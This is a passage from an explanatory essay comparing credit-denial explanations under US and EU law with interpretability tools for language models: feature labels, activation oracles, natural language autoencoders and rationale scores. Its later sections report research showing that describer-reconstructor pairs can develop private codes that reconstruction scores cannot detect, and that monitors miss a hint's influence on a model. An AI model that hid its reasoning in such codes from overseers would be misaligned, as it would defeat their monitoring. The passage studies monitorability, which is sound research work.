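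In its example, a lender considers references from banks but ignores those from finance companies. The lender must write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would also cover the references it ignored. A lender that scores the two kinds of reference as distinct factors must treat them separately in its notices. A lender also may not tick the "closest identifiable factor" on the form when the actual factor isn't listed.

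One of the sample forms lists 23 reasons, three of them about residence: length of residence, temporary residence, and the lender's inability to verify residence. None of the 23 is about where the applicant lives, so a lender whose model penalised the applicant's postcode cannot tick "length of residence" and must add the reason to the form or write it under "other".

The rule is less clear about factors that a model merges before scoring. If software combines postcode and length of residence into a "residential stability index" and then scores only the index, the lender can argue that the index is the factor it scored. An auditor would reply that the name is not specific. The references example doesn't resolve this, since it assumes a system whose factors a person would recognise.

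The CFPB also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, though it sets no fixed number. To choose the reasons, a lender may find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark. It may also use the average for all applicants, or any other method that gives substantially similar results.

The choice of comparison can push a decisive factor down the list. In the running example, suppose that people who only just pass, with 605 points, typically lose 3 points for income, 2 for late payments and 35 for postcode. The applicant lost 10, 15 and 40, so she falls short of them by 7, 13 and 5 points. Postcode ranks last, although it is the only one of the three factors whose removal would have got her the loan. The lender might still list postcode when there are only three factors, but it could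 easily fall outside the top four in a model with thirty.

For a few years lenders also had guidance on how the rule applied to AI. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addressed credit decisions based on complex algorithms, and circular 2023-03 addressed how to use the sample forms properly. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on May 12, 2025, when the bureau withdrew 67 documents together. *Federal Agency Interpretation*, from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy organisation, notes that the withdrawal notice did not dispute the documents' content or conclusions.

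Lenders must still give applicants specific reasons, but they no longer have current guidance from the bureau on what counts as "specific" when a machine-learning model does the scoring.

*What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado must show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and give them a way to correct mistakes. A complete list has the right level of detail for finding mistakes but not for finding the cause of the denial, because the postcode would be listed whether it lowered the applicant's score by 40 points or had no effect.

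### The €10 phone contract

The problem has come up in European law. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known in the proceedings as CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how Dun & Bradstreet had calculated her score, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found this explanation insufficient. According to a second court, the information she received even suggested that her credit was very good.

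The second court appointed an expert, who thought CK should get her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The court then asked the Court of Justice what is required by the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

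In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Giving them only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. But a company cannot withhold an explanation on the grounds that the procedure is complex. People must be able to understand which of their data the company used, so that they can contest the decision.

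Under the judgment, the Austrian court could accept as sufficient a statement of how far a change in the personal data would have led to a different result. Such a counterfactual is much closer to the postcode sentence than the bare name of a factor, which Regulation B accepts.

Neither legal text discusses the five sentences from the lending example, but most of them are easy to classify. The table also includes the full formula for comparison.

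| What the lender sends | Regulation B | GDPR after C-203/22 |
|---|---|---|
| "The score was below the threshold" | Expressly insufficient | Fails, since it identifies none of the data used |
| "Personal and financial factors" | Almost certainly too vague | Fails for the same reason |
| "Income lowered the score" | Names a scored factor but leaves out a principal reason | Probably fails, since it covers one of three factors |
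| "Late payments counted against the applicant" | Same as for income | Same as for income |
| Postcode cost 40 points and decided the outcome | Gives more about postcode than the rule requires; any other principal reason must appear too | Close to what the Court suggests, but should also mention income and late payments |
| The full scoring formula | Fails unless the lender picks out the principal reasons | Fails on its own |

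A lender could make the postcode sentence meet European requirements by adding that neither a typical income nor a clean payment record alone would have been enough.

These standards protect applicants, but auditors are entitled to more information. The GDPR gives supervisory authorities access to all the information they need for their tasks. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, the Court of Justice requires it to give the disputed information to the authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. So an auditor with those powers could demand both the formula, which would be useless to CK, and a sentence stating that R17 comes from the postcode.

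## Descriptions that fit many cases equally well

The auditor learned almost nothing from "Income lowered the score", because it could have been said of nearly any refusal. The same problem arises on a much larger scale when researchers describe the internals of language models. They want short descriptions of millions of components and states, but the short descriptions in use are far fewer, so many components and states end up sharing one.

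### Labels for the parts of an activation

While a language model processes a text, each of its layers computes an activation, a list of often several thousand numbers, for every token (a word or part of a word). Nobody can read these lists directly, so researchers sometimes break them up with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of patterns and rebuilds each activation by adding a few of them together. Each pattern is called a feature, and it "fires" on a token if the autoencoder uses it there. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that the training rewards only accurate rebuilding from few patterns, whether or not anyone can tell what the patterns stand for. Someone therefore has to work out what each feature stands for after the autoencoder is trained.

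A dictionary can have 100,000 to 10 million features, so researchers usually use a language model to label them. The model reads the texts on which a feature fires most strongly and writes a short label, such as "plural nouns". Another language model then scores the label. In detection scoring, it uses the label to predict whether the feature fires on a new text. In fuzzing, it judges whether marked tokens in the text fit the label. In simulation, it predicts how strongly the feature fires on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values.

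A label can do well on these tests without singling out its feature. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined a published collection of 722 features from two small language models, which experts had labelled by hand. The experts used only 235 distinct labels, and 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other. They labelled 101 features "plural nouns", although their own notes recorded differences among these features. One note read "algebra contexts", another "scientific contexts" and a third "multiple languages".

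To measure how far a label narrows things down, McCann uses the mutual information between the feature F and its label A:

I(F; A) = log₂ N − Σ (nₐ/N) log₂ nₐ

N is the number of features and nₐ is the number with label a. The first term is the number of bits needed to identify one of the N features. The second is the average number of bits still needed after the reader sees the label.

Suppose the lender's model is a neural network, and a sparse autoencoder finds eight features in it. Four are labelled "address", two "repayment record", one "income" and one "age of car". Identifying one feature out of eight takes 3 bits. A reader who sees "address" still has four candidates and needs 2 more bits, a reader who sees "repayment record" needs 1 more, and a reader who sees either of the other labels needs none. On average the reader needs 4/8 × 2 + 2/8 × 1 = 1.25 more bits, so the labels provide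 1.75 of the 3 bits. The label "address" is accurate for all four of its features, but if only one of them responds to postcodes, an auditor who learns that an "address" feature lowered the score doesn't know whether to suspend the model.

For the 722 real features, the labels provide 6.65 of a possible 9.50 bits, or 70%. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to having to choose, on average, among about seven equally likely features. The ambiguity varies widely between labels. 129 features have a unique label, while 101 share the label "plural nouns", which accounts for about a third of the missing bits.

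### Why the usual scores miss shared labels

Detection scoring compares a label with one feature at a time. If "plural nouns" scores 0.95 for a feature, the label is good at predicting when that feature fires, but it might predict a hundred other features equally well. McCann proves that two features with the same label must get the same score if they fire on the same test texts.

The proof applies only if the two features behave identically throughout the test. If one of them fires only in algebra texts, the label "plural nouns" will produce false positives on recipes and score lower on a test that includes them. How much detection scoring misses therefore depends on how hard the test texts are. McCann accepts that the assumption is strong, and expects features with the same label to have similar but not identical scores in practice.

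McCann's proposed remedy, discrimination scoring, deliberately includes the hard texts. In the suggested set-up, the scorer takes the eight features that fire on the sets of texts most similar to the original feature's. For each of these neighbours, it draws four pairs of texts. In each pair, the original feature alone fires on one text and the neighbour alone fires on the other. A language model reads the original feature's label and estimates the chance that the feature fires on each text. The score is the share of pairs in which the text that the original feature fires on gets the higher estimate.

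For example, one feature might fire on "the roots of this equation" and its neighbour on "chop the onions". The label "plural nouns" fits both, so the language model can only guess and the score is about 0.5. The label "plural nouns in algebra" would score close to 1. The method needs roughly 32 times as many queries as a single detection score, and it can't separate features that always fire together, because no suitable pairs exist.

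McCann also suggests an easier correction, which is to divide a label's detection score by the number of features that share it. "Plural nouns" would then lose 99% of its score. But this penalty seems too easy to avoid by rewording the label. The experts called another 19 features "plural NPs" (noun phrases), which means nearly the same thing but counts as a separate label.

McCann did not try discrimination scoring on any features, so we don't know whether it would change which labels look good. The count comes from one collection, and its fifteen most common labels all concern singular and plural or gender. The experts seem to have been studying a few points of grammar, so their features probably share labels more often than a random sample would. McCann thinks features will share machine-written labels at least as often, since the models that write them see fewer examples, but this plausible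 prediction is untested.

Some shared labels are also harmless, as McCann notes, because a model may represent the same concept in several layers. A researcher using these tools can see a feature's number and layer, so she doesn't need the label to find it. She needs to know how the feature differs from its neighbours, and discrimination scoring would test that more directly than the count of bits does. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, likewise classes evidence for a label as stronger if the label distinguishes its feature from similar ones.

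A more basic weakness of the standard scores is that a rule can earn them without reading the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs on Neuronpedia, a public website for such features. The software that built the tests had marked an average of 3.6 tokens in texts where the feature did not fire and 1.9 in texts where it did. A rule that only counts marks, given how many the non-firing examples carry, reaches an accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels.

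Chen doesn't show that the language models exploited this clue or that published feature rankings are wrong, but a score of 0.838 on these tests is weak evidence that the label helped. A simple check is to score each feature again with another feature's label. On texts without such clues, one scorer's predictions correlated with the real activity at 0.331 when given the right label and 0.013 when given a shuffled one. Shuffling exposes labels that contribute nothing, but it would rarely expose a label that also fits neighbouring features, because the substitute usually comes from an unrelated feature.

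### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle lets the reader ask her own question, whereas a label is the same whatever she wants to know. The oracle is a language model given extra training so that it can take in another model's activations together with a question in English. In one part of the training, according to the AI company Anthropic, it answers yes-or-no questions such as "Does this text express a positive sentiment?" In another, it predicts the text just before or after the point where the researchers took the activation. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2026) found that oracles could recover facts that had been trained into a model, even when the input text did not contain them.

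Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested published oracles on tasks that matter for safety. They asked the oracles about 77 points in a language model's solutions to problems in geometry, physics, logic and other fields. A second language model classed 49.4% of the answers as vague or generic. An answer like "the model is checking a step in its calculation" is hard to prove wrong because it fits almost any solution.

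The oracle's specific answers were seldom right. Language models often interrupt their reasoning with a word like "Wait" and change course. Jakkli and colleagues collected such turns from 2,000 arithmetic solutions, choosing ones where the reason was not obvious from the preceding text, and asked the oracle why the model was about to change course. About 10% of the answers were both correct and specific. After they removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text, about 5% were left, or roughly 100 of 2,300 turns.

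They removed those cases because the oracle had been trained extensively to predict nearby text. It can work out the neighbouring words from an activation and base its answer on them, which tells an overseer nothing she couldn't learn by reading the text. To see how often this happened, they edited 15 solutions to give the model a different reason to change course, but left the words at the turn unchanged. Whenever the oracle's answer changed correctly, it repeated a keyword from just before the turn.

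Their cleanest test kept the words the same and varied only the model's situation. They wrote 25 pairs of problems, each with a complete version and one that left out something the solver needed. For example, one version gave a swimming pool's length and width and the other only its area. They then found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that occurred in solutions to both versions. For 53 of them, the oracle gave the same verdict for both versions on whether information was missing. It never identified what was missing, and it reported a gap 59% of the time when there was none. An overseer learns almost nothing from a verdict that hardly ever changes with the facts, however specific it sounds.

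The oracles did better on tasks closer to their training. In a test of just 15 questions, one oracle picked the right reason for a change of course from four options 66% of the time, against 47% for a language model that saw only the words where the change occurred. When researchers nudged a model towards talking like a pirate, an oracle detected this before it showed in the model's writing. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, describes the limitations as apparently fixable.

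Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to fix them in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, which shares an author with the critique. The biggest improvement came from new training questions. A language model split another model's reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second half that would be hard to answer from the text of the first half, but might be possible to answer from the activations there. They also built AObench, a set of tests that includes scores for vagueness and hallucination.

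Bauer and colleagues' full recipe raised the score on the vagueness test from 0.076 to 0.205, where 0 is chance and higher means more specific. Hallucination apparently got worse at first, which they attribute to the new questions. An oracle that makes more specific claims gives a judge more to mark as wrong. The hallucination score (higher seems to be better) then rose from 68.8% to 84.6% as they added their other changes, though they still report frequent hallucinations. An oracle could do well on the hallucination test by being vague, or on the vagueness test by being confidently wrong, so the two scores are much more informative together.

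They also argue that the earlier study made oracles look worse than they are. Suppose an oracle gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 when a model is just agreeing with its user and 0.1 when it isn't. It will answer "no" every time and be right in half of a balanced set of cases, although its probabilities separate the two groups perfectly. AUC measures this separation. It is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher probability than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a test for this kind of agreement, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83.

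This is a good reply to some of the negative results, but Jakkli and colleagues had already used AUC in their own test of this behaviour and got only 0.60, on 20 prompts. An overseer also can't use the hidden signal directly. If the oracle answers "no" every time, its answers contain no information, so someone has to read the probabilities and use cases with known answers to set the threshold for "yes".

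### Descriptions good enough to rebuild the activation

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), from Anthropic, need neither labels nor questions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. The verbalizer receives an activation and describes it in four or five snippets of English. The reconstructor receives only this description and is trained to rebuild the activation from it. The verbalizer gets a larger reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original activation.

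Before this training starts, both models learn from summaries written by Claude, Anthropic's language model. Without that step, the verbalizer writes nonsense. During training, a penalty keeps its writing close to the style of the summaries, because the reward doesn't require readable text.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − r(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

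Here h is the activation, z its description, r(z) the rebuilt activation and h̄ the average of all activations. A reconstructor that ignores the description and always returns the average scores 0, and one that rebuilds activations perfectly scores 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8.

Unlike detection scoring, this measure does penalise shared descriptions. The reconstructor can return only one vector for each description. The vector with the smallest average squared distance from a group of activations is their mean, so an ideal reconstructor returns m(z), the mean of all activations that receive the description z. For every activation,

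h − h̄ = (h − m(z)) + (m(z) − h̄)

If we square both sides and average, the cross term vanishes, because h − m(z) averages to zero within each description. The total variance V is therefore the variance within descriptions, W, plus the variance between them, B. What the ideal reconstructor gets wrong is exactly W, so

FVE = 1 − W/V = B/V

Suppose an activation is a single number, equally likely to be 1, 3, 7 or 9. Its mean is 5 and its variance is 10.

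| Which activations share a description | Bits resolved, out of 2 | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0 | 0 |
| 1 with 3, and 7 with 9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 with 9, and 3 with 7 | 1 | 0 |
| None | 2 | 1 |

The descriptions in the two middle rows rule out equally many possibilities, but only the first of them earns any reward. When activations share a description, the reward drops a little if they are close together and a lot if they are far apart. In the third row both groups have a mean of 5, so the description doesn't help the reconstructor. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best achievable score for the released NLAs also depends only on the mean activation for each description, even though these NLAs use a different formula because they rescale every vector to length one.

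Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests whose answers they knew to check whether the descriptions became more informative with training. Scores rose for all three Claude models, but some gains were small. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on the classification test, so most of that ability came from the practice summaries rather than the training in reconstruction. The researchers also concede that a language model with the full input text would probably do well on all five tests.

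A harder test by Lek and colleagues shows a clearer gain. They compare descriptions of nearly identical sentences, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and ask who lent the book. A description that mentions only the loan of a book scores zero because it fits both sentences. On three open models, scores roughly doubled within the first few hundred training steps, so the descriptions were becoming more specific to the sentence each one described.

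However, many of the specifics are false. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA named a source that the text did not contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were correct more often than claims about names or quotations, and that claims which recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable. They sensibly advise people to read the descriptions for themes, but this makes readers rely more on statements that fit many texts.

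Lek and colleagues tested four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models and found that the source text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of their claims. Some of the unsupported claims might still be true of the activation. A description with many errors can evidently still identify its case, because a language model given the same descriptions could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

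Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw no change in the rate of false claims during training, but Lek and colleagues saw more false claims as reconstruction improved. They then tried a reward that also counts information the mean misses. On one model, Gemma-3-12B, this cut the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78% to 61%, with almost no loss in classification performance.

### Rebuilding an activation and answering an auditor

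Variance explained weights each difference between activations by its size, but the auditor cares about one particular difference. Suppose the lender's model sometimes penalises a postcode, and whether it is doing so accounts for 2% of the variance in its activations, independently of everything else. A description that covers everything except the penalty would explain 98% of the variance, while the description she needs, which could mention only the penalty, would explain 2%. Actual NLAs leave 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained, so their descriptions could omit much larger differences than this one.

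An explanation can also score well when its words don't mean what the auditor thinks they mean. For example, a verbalizer might write "income" whenever the activation concerns postcodes and "postcode" whenever it concerns income. A reconstructor trained alongside it could learn to swap the words back, so the reconstruction score would be unaffected. The auditor would read that income had lowered the score the model assigned, and would approve the model. Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no score based on reconstruction alone can detect such a consistent swap.

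Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which is evidence against codes that depend on exact wording. A code that swaps two ideas might survive translation, though, because the reconstructor would still map the French word for "income" to postcodes. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that, in artificial settings where the truth is known, pairs of describers and reconstructors consistently developed private codes, in which the reconstruction relied on false wording.

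Šekrst and Geld distinguish more generally between identifying an activation and describing what it does. Denamganaï tested something similar on two open models. For each of about a hundred conversations, a language model wrote a short true account, then wrote up to eight false versions by changing one or two of its claims. Another language model had to pick the true account using only the NLA's description of one activation near the end of the conversation.

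Some false accounts are easy to spot from their wording, so Denamganaï also ran the test with a description from the wrong conversation as a baseline. For Qwen2.5-7B, the true account beat the altered ones 56.3% of the time with the wrong description and 61.5% with the right one. The right description closed only 12% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. For Gemma-3-12B, it closed about 25%. Reading the conversation itself closed almost all of the gap. When the alternatives were true accounts of other conversations, the right account won 86% of the time for Qwen. The descriptions were usually enough to identify the conversation, but not to establish what had happened in it. This may be partly because the activation holds too little information about what happened, since a simple statistical classifier that read it directly did little better against the altered accounts.

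In those tests an overseer could have found the answer by reading the conversation, but in a second experiment that would not have been enough. Denamganaï gave Qwen2.5-7B multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion, and asked whether the hint had caused the model's answer. Only a second run without the hint could show that, much as the auditor has to resubmit an application with a different postcode. A classifier trained on the activations could partly distinguish the answers caused by the hint from the others, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint.

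## Explanations the overseer could have predicted

A description can fit only one case and still give the overseer no new information, if she has already seen that case. For example, someone who has read a conversation doesn't need a tool to identify it. The lender's remark about late payments has the same weakness, since the auditor could have written it herself.

### Surprise and average information

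An explanation E is predictable to the extent that someone with only the baseline B could work out what it will be. The conditional entropy H(E | B) measures how much is left to guess, and it limits what the explanation can tell her about any question Q:

I(Q; E | B) ≤ H(E | B)

If the overseer can predict the explanation with certainty, the right-hand side is zero and she learns nothing from it. An unpredictable explanation may also be useless. If software picked one of the 23 reasons on the sample credit form uniformly at random, each explanation would surprise her by log₂ 23 ≈ 4.5 bits, but she would learn nothing about the model.

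An overseer can't dismiss every explanation she expected, because most reports from a well-run lender should be unsurprising. Suppose a lender's software checks every refusal for a postcode penalty and prints "fault" if it finds one and "routine" if it doesn't. The software never makes a mistake, and 5% of refusals have the fault. The surprise of a message with probability p is −log₂ p bits, so each "routine" carries 0.07 bits and each "fault" carries 4.32. The average is 0.95 × 0.07 + 0.05 × 4.32 = 0.29 bits per refusal. If a second lender's software prints "routine" for every refusal, its messages carry no information.

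The two programs print the same word for 95 refusals in 100. The first lender's "routine" is informative because the software would have printed something else if there had been a fault. The auditor therefore can't judge a predictable message by its wording, and has to find out what the program would have printed in other circumstances. She could wait for a "fault", but even a working check has almost a 5% chance of printing "routine" 59 times in a row. Submitting an application that she knows will incur a postcode penalty is much quicker.

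The remark about late payments is uninformative to her only if every lender penalises them. If one lender in twenty ignored them, she would learn a little from a truthful lender's remark and a lot from its absence.

Denamganaï scores descriptions of activations by how surprising they are. The score is −log μ, where μ is the share of activations for which the description is true. "The model is processing text" is true for all of them, so it scores zero. This is a good way to detect empty statements, but it also gives high scores to rare facts that nobody needs. A description that gave the exact number of words in the prompt would score well, although an overseer with the prompt could count them.

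### Information that a particular reader can use

What an overseer could have predicted depends on her abilities as well as her files, and ordinary mutual information takes no account of abilities. In 2020, Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed a measure called usable information, or V-information, that counts only what a given class of readers can extract. The class, V, is usually a type of neural network. H_V(Y) is the lowest average of −log(probability given to the correct answer) that any reader in the class can achieve when predicting Y without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest it can achieve with X. The usable information is the difference:

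I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) illustrates the idea with encryption. Encrypting a text leaves its Shannon information about Y unchanged but makes that information much harder to use, and decrypting it makes the information usable again. If V contains every possible function, the usable information equals the Shannon information.

Usable information helps with the case of the lender that printed its whole scoring formula, in which the term R17 concealed a postcode penalty. Suppose that auditors who have only the formula can do no better than guess whether such a model relies on postcode, so their uncertainty is one bit. With a short note on where R17 comes from, they are 90% confident in their answers and right 90% of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The note therefore gives them 0.53 bits of usable information, but gives none to a programmer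 who could have traced R17 unaided. Processing can never increase ordinary information, but it can increase usable information, so an explanation can inform an overseer even if her files already implied everything in it.

The drawback is that the answer depends on the class of readers. Researchers nearly always use language models as the readers, and a sentence that helps a small language model may be obvious to an auditor, or the reverse.

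### REV and the vacuous rationale

*REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) used this idea to score free-text rationales. Earlier scores compared how often a model predicted an answer correctly with and without the rationale, so a rationale could score well just by containing the answer. REV compares each rationale with a "vacuous" one, which combines the question and the answer in one sentence. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator", the vacuous rationale is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator."

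Call the answer y, the rationale r and the vacuous rationale b. After a language model has written b, the researchers train two copies of another model, T5 Large, on correct answers and human-written rationales. One copy, g′, learns to predict the answer from b alone. The other, g, learns to predict it from r and b together. The score is

REV = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b)

A positive score means the rationale made the answer more probable than the vacuous sentence did. A score of zero means it added nothing, and a negative score usually means it supported a different answer.

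The sentence contains the answer, but the model reads it without the original question, so it has to predict which word was the answer. In the mushroom sentence, this could be "refrigerator" or "mushrooms".

One test question was "How is a dog likely to communicate with another dog?", with the answer "bark". A human-written rationale, which defined a bark as the sharp cry of a dog, fox or seal and added that dogs use it to communicate, scored 2.11. "Bark is covering", a sentence from a database of general facts, scored −4.37. If the logarithms are natural, the rationale made "bark" about eight times as probable, and the database sentence made it about one-eightieth as probable. Over 250 questions, the human-written rationales averaged 1.14, and database sentences that merely contained the answer averaged 0.26.

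On ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, human-written rationales averaged 0.79, and rationales that a model wrote after seeing the correct answer averaged 0.78. When the model also had to find the answer, the average was 0.58 if it answered first and 0.56 if it wrote the rationale first. Crowd workers who judged 230 of the questions put the four groups in the same order. Two of the earlier metrics ranked the last two groups in the opposite order, and also rated vacuous rationales highly. On e-SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, even the human-written rationales averaged only 0.08, because most followed a template such as "A implies B".

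An explanation can get a high REV score even when the answer it supports is wrong. Chen and colleagues scored the step-by-step reasoning of two large language models, GPT-3 and LaMDA. GPT-3 averaged 0.92 and answered 77% of the questions correctly, while LaMDA averaged 0.99 but answered only 59% correctly. Both models' reasoning added new information even when it supported a wrong answer.

A more serious limitation for an overseer is that REV measures information about the answer, while she wants information about the model. The rationale "People who miss payments often default" would support a refusal whether or not the lender's model had used the applicant's payment history. So although a score near zero is a good reason to think a rationale is empty, a high score doesn't show that the overseer has learned how the model works.

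### Rationales that give away the answer

Some near-restatements score well on REV. Asked "What is likely to happen if you're doing housework all day?", a model answered "get tired". Its rationale was little more than the question and answer joined together, but it scored 1.36, above the average of 1.14 for human-written rationales in the sample of 250. The score may be high because the repetition helped the evaluating model guess which words were the answer.

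Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this problem in *RORA* using StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that require some background knowledge. One question is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human-written rationale gives relevant facts, such as that people can ride horses. The researchers added versions that gave away the answer and computed several scores, including a RORA score without its safeguards.

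| Rationale | REV | RORA without safeguards | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | −0.038 | 0.121 | 0.115 |
| Relevant facts, then "The answer is True" | 0.145 | 0.673 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer joined in a sentence | −0.005 | 0.505 | 0.043 |
| "The answer is True" | 0.147 | 0.673 | 0.038 |

REV scores "The answer is True" highest of the rationales in the table and the relevant facts lowest. Without its safeguards, RORA also scores the bare answer about as high as any rationale in the table. The bare answer gets 0.673, close to 0.693, which is one bit in natural logarithms and the most anyone could learn about an evenly balanced true-or-false question.

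RORA's safeguards work in three steps. First, a very simple model learns to guess the answer from the rationale alone. It is too weak to follow an argument, so the words it relies on are probably giveaways. Second, another model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer while the correct answer stays the same, so the training data includes rationales with "The answer is False" for questions whose answer is true. Third, the evaluating model trains on all the versions, with a penalty for using any clue that works in one version and fails in another. The final score compares its predictions with those of a model that sees only the question.

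With the safeguards, adding "The answer is True" to the facts hardly changes their score. RORA also ranked rationales by four language models in the same order as human judges did: GPT-4 (0.283), GPT-3.5 (0.253), Llama 2 (0.100) and Flan-T5 (0.061). REV ranked the two weakest models highest. For individual rationales, RORA's scores had a correlation of 0.36 with human judgments, and REV's 0.05. Since 0.36 is still modest, RORA seems better suited to comparing sources of explanations than to judging a single explanation.

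REV did much better on ECQA, where the possible answers change from question to question. Human-written rationales scored 0.284, and those that only revealed the answer scored almost zero. REV is weakest when the same few answers are always possible, as with a lender's model, which can only refuse or grant a loan.

A score should give no credit for restating the model's answer only if the reader already knows that answer. The auditor knows about the refusal, so a score like RORA's suits her. An applicant still waiting for a decision would learn a lot from "The answer is no".

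### Later measures

Researchers have continued to use both ideas, a baseline and a correction for giveaways, often with simpler methods. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) used pointwise mutual information to measure how much support a model's written reasoning adds for its answer. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) measured the usable information in rationales on seven datasets. It was within 0.005 of zero on five of them, 0.178 on school mathematics problems, and −0.222 on judging the tone of film reviews, where the rationales apparently made the answer harder to predict. Datasets with longer rationales tended to have more usable information (a correlation of 0.895), but the correlation probably depends heavily on the two extreme datasets.

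Other measures use a language model to judge directly whether a rationale is informative. In *Believing without Seeing* (2025), GPT-4o lists everything in a rationale that goes beyond the answer it supports, and the rationale counts as informative if the list has at least one item. In *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026), which concerns misinformation, a language model rates from 1 to 5 how much new knowledge a rationale provides beyond the claim itself. These methods are much easier to apply than REV because they don't require training an evaluator. But a rationale can pass the first test with one trivial detail, and the ratings in the second don't correspond to a definite number of bits.

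*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) tests whether part of one model's reasoning helps another model, and gives no credit if that part reveals the answer. On examples that people had labelled, the software that checks for revealed answers had F1 scores between 0.70 and 0.82, a measure that reflects both missed cases and false alarms. The software therefore makes a fair number of mistakes, and each revealed answer it misses inflates the reasoning's score.

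### Descriptions of activations against the input text

The obvious baseline for a description of a model's activations is the text the model was reading. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) asked whether existing methods for describing activations provide privileged information, meaning information that someone can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not through black-box access, such as prompting the model.

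Both tested methods use a second language model, the verbalizer, to answer questions about the first model's activations. Latent Interpretation Tuning trains the verbalizer to do this, using the activations of every token at one layer. Patchscopes needs no training when the two models are the same. It inserts the activation of a single token into the verbalizer at each layer in turn, and is scored as correct if any of the outputs contains the right answer.

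The questions, such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays, came from tests that earlier researchers had used. Li and colleagues added a control in which they gave the same language model the input text and the question but no activations. These are the average accuracies on six kinds of question.

| What the second model received | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, with training | 0.64 | 0.61 |
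| Activations, with Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| The input text alone | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The trained verbalizer beat a model that saw only the text on some questions. For Llama 3, it named the athlete's sport 84% of the time, compared with 76% for the text-only model, but it named the country a dish comes from 45% of the time, compared with 58%. A good result on these questions is not evidence of privileged information, because a model that never sees the activations does just as well overall.

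That leaves open how the verbalizers found their answers. They might have recovered the text from the activations and then answered from general knowledge. To test whether this was possible, Li and colleagues trained an inversion model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations, then gave only the reconstructed text to an ordinary copy of Llama 3. When the inversion model had the activations of every token, Llama 3 answered correctly 64% of the time on average, the same as the trained verbalizer. The activations therefore contain enough of the text for a model to answer this way, but the test doesn't show that the verbalizers do so.

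In a third test, Li and colleagues trained the first model on biographies of invented people, so that it knew facts the verbalizer didn't. The verbalizer then answered questions from the activations that a person's name produced. When the facts fitted the names, as when someone with a Spanish-sounding name came from Spain, the trained verbalizer gave the right country 72% of the time. This fell to 3% when the facts were shuffled so that names were no longer a clue, and the verbalizer's answers then matched the stereotypes better than they matched what the first model had learned. When the names and facts were entirely made up, both methods scored zero on every question.

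Li and colleagues also ran the reverse test, in which they trained the verbalizer, but not the first model, on facts about made-up people. A faithful description of the first model would contain none of these facts, but the verbalizer's answers still matched them 12% to 45% of the time. Some of these matches could be lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers.

The same thing could easily mislead the auditor. Suppose a verbalizer reports that the lender's model associates an applicant's postcode with unpaid debts. The association might come from the lender's model, or the verbalizer might have learned it from the internet. If the verbalizer makes the same claim when given only the application, its report is no evidence that the lender's model makes the association.

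### What activations can add

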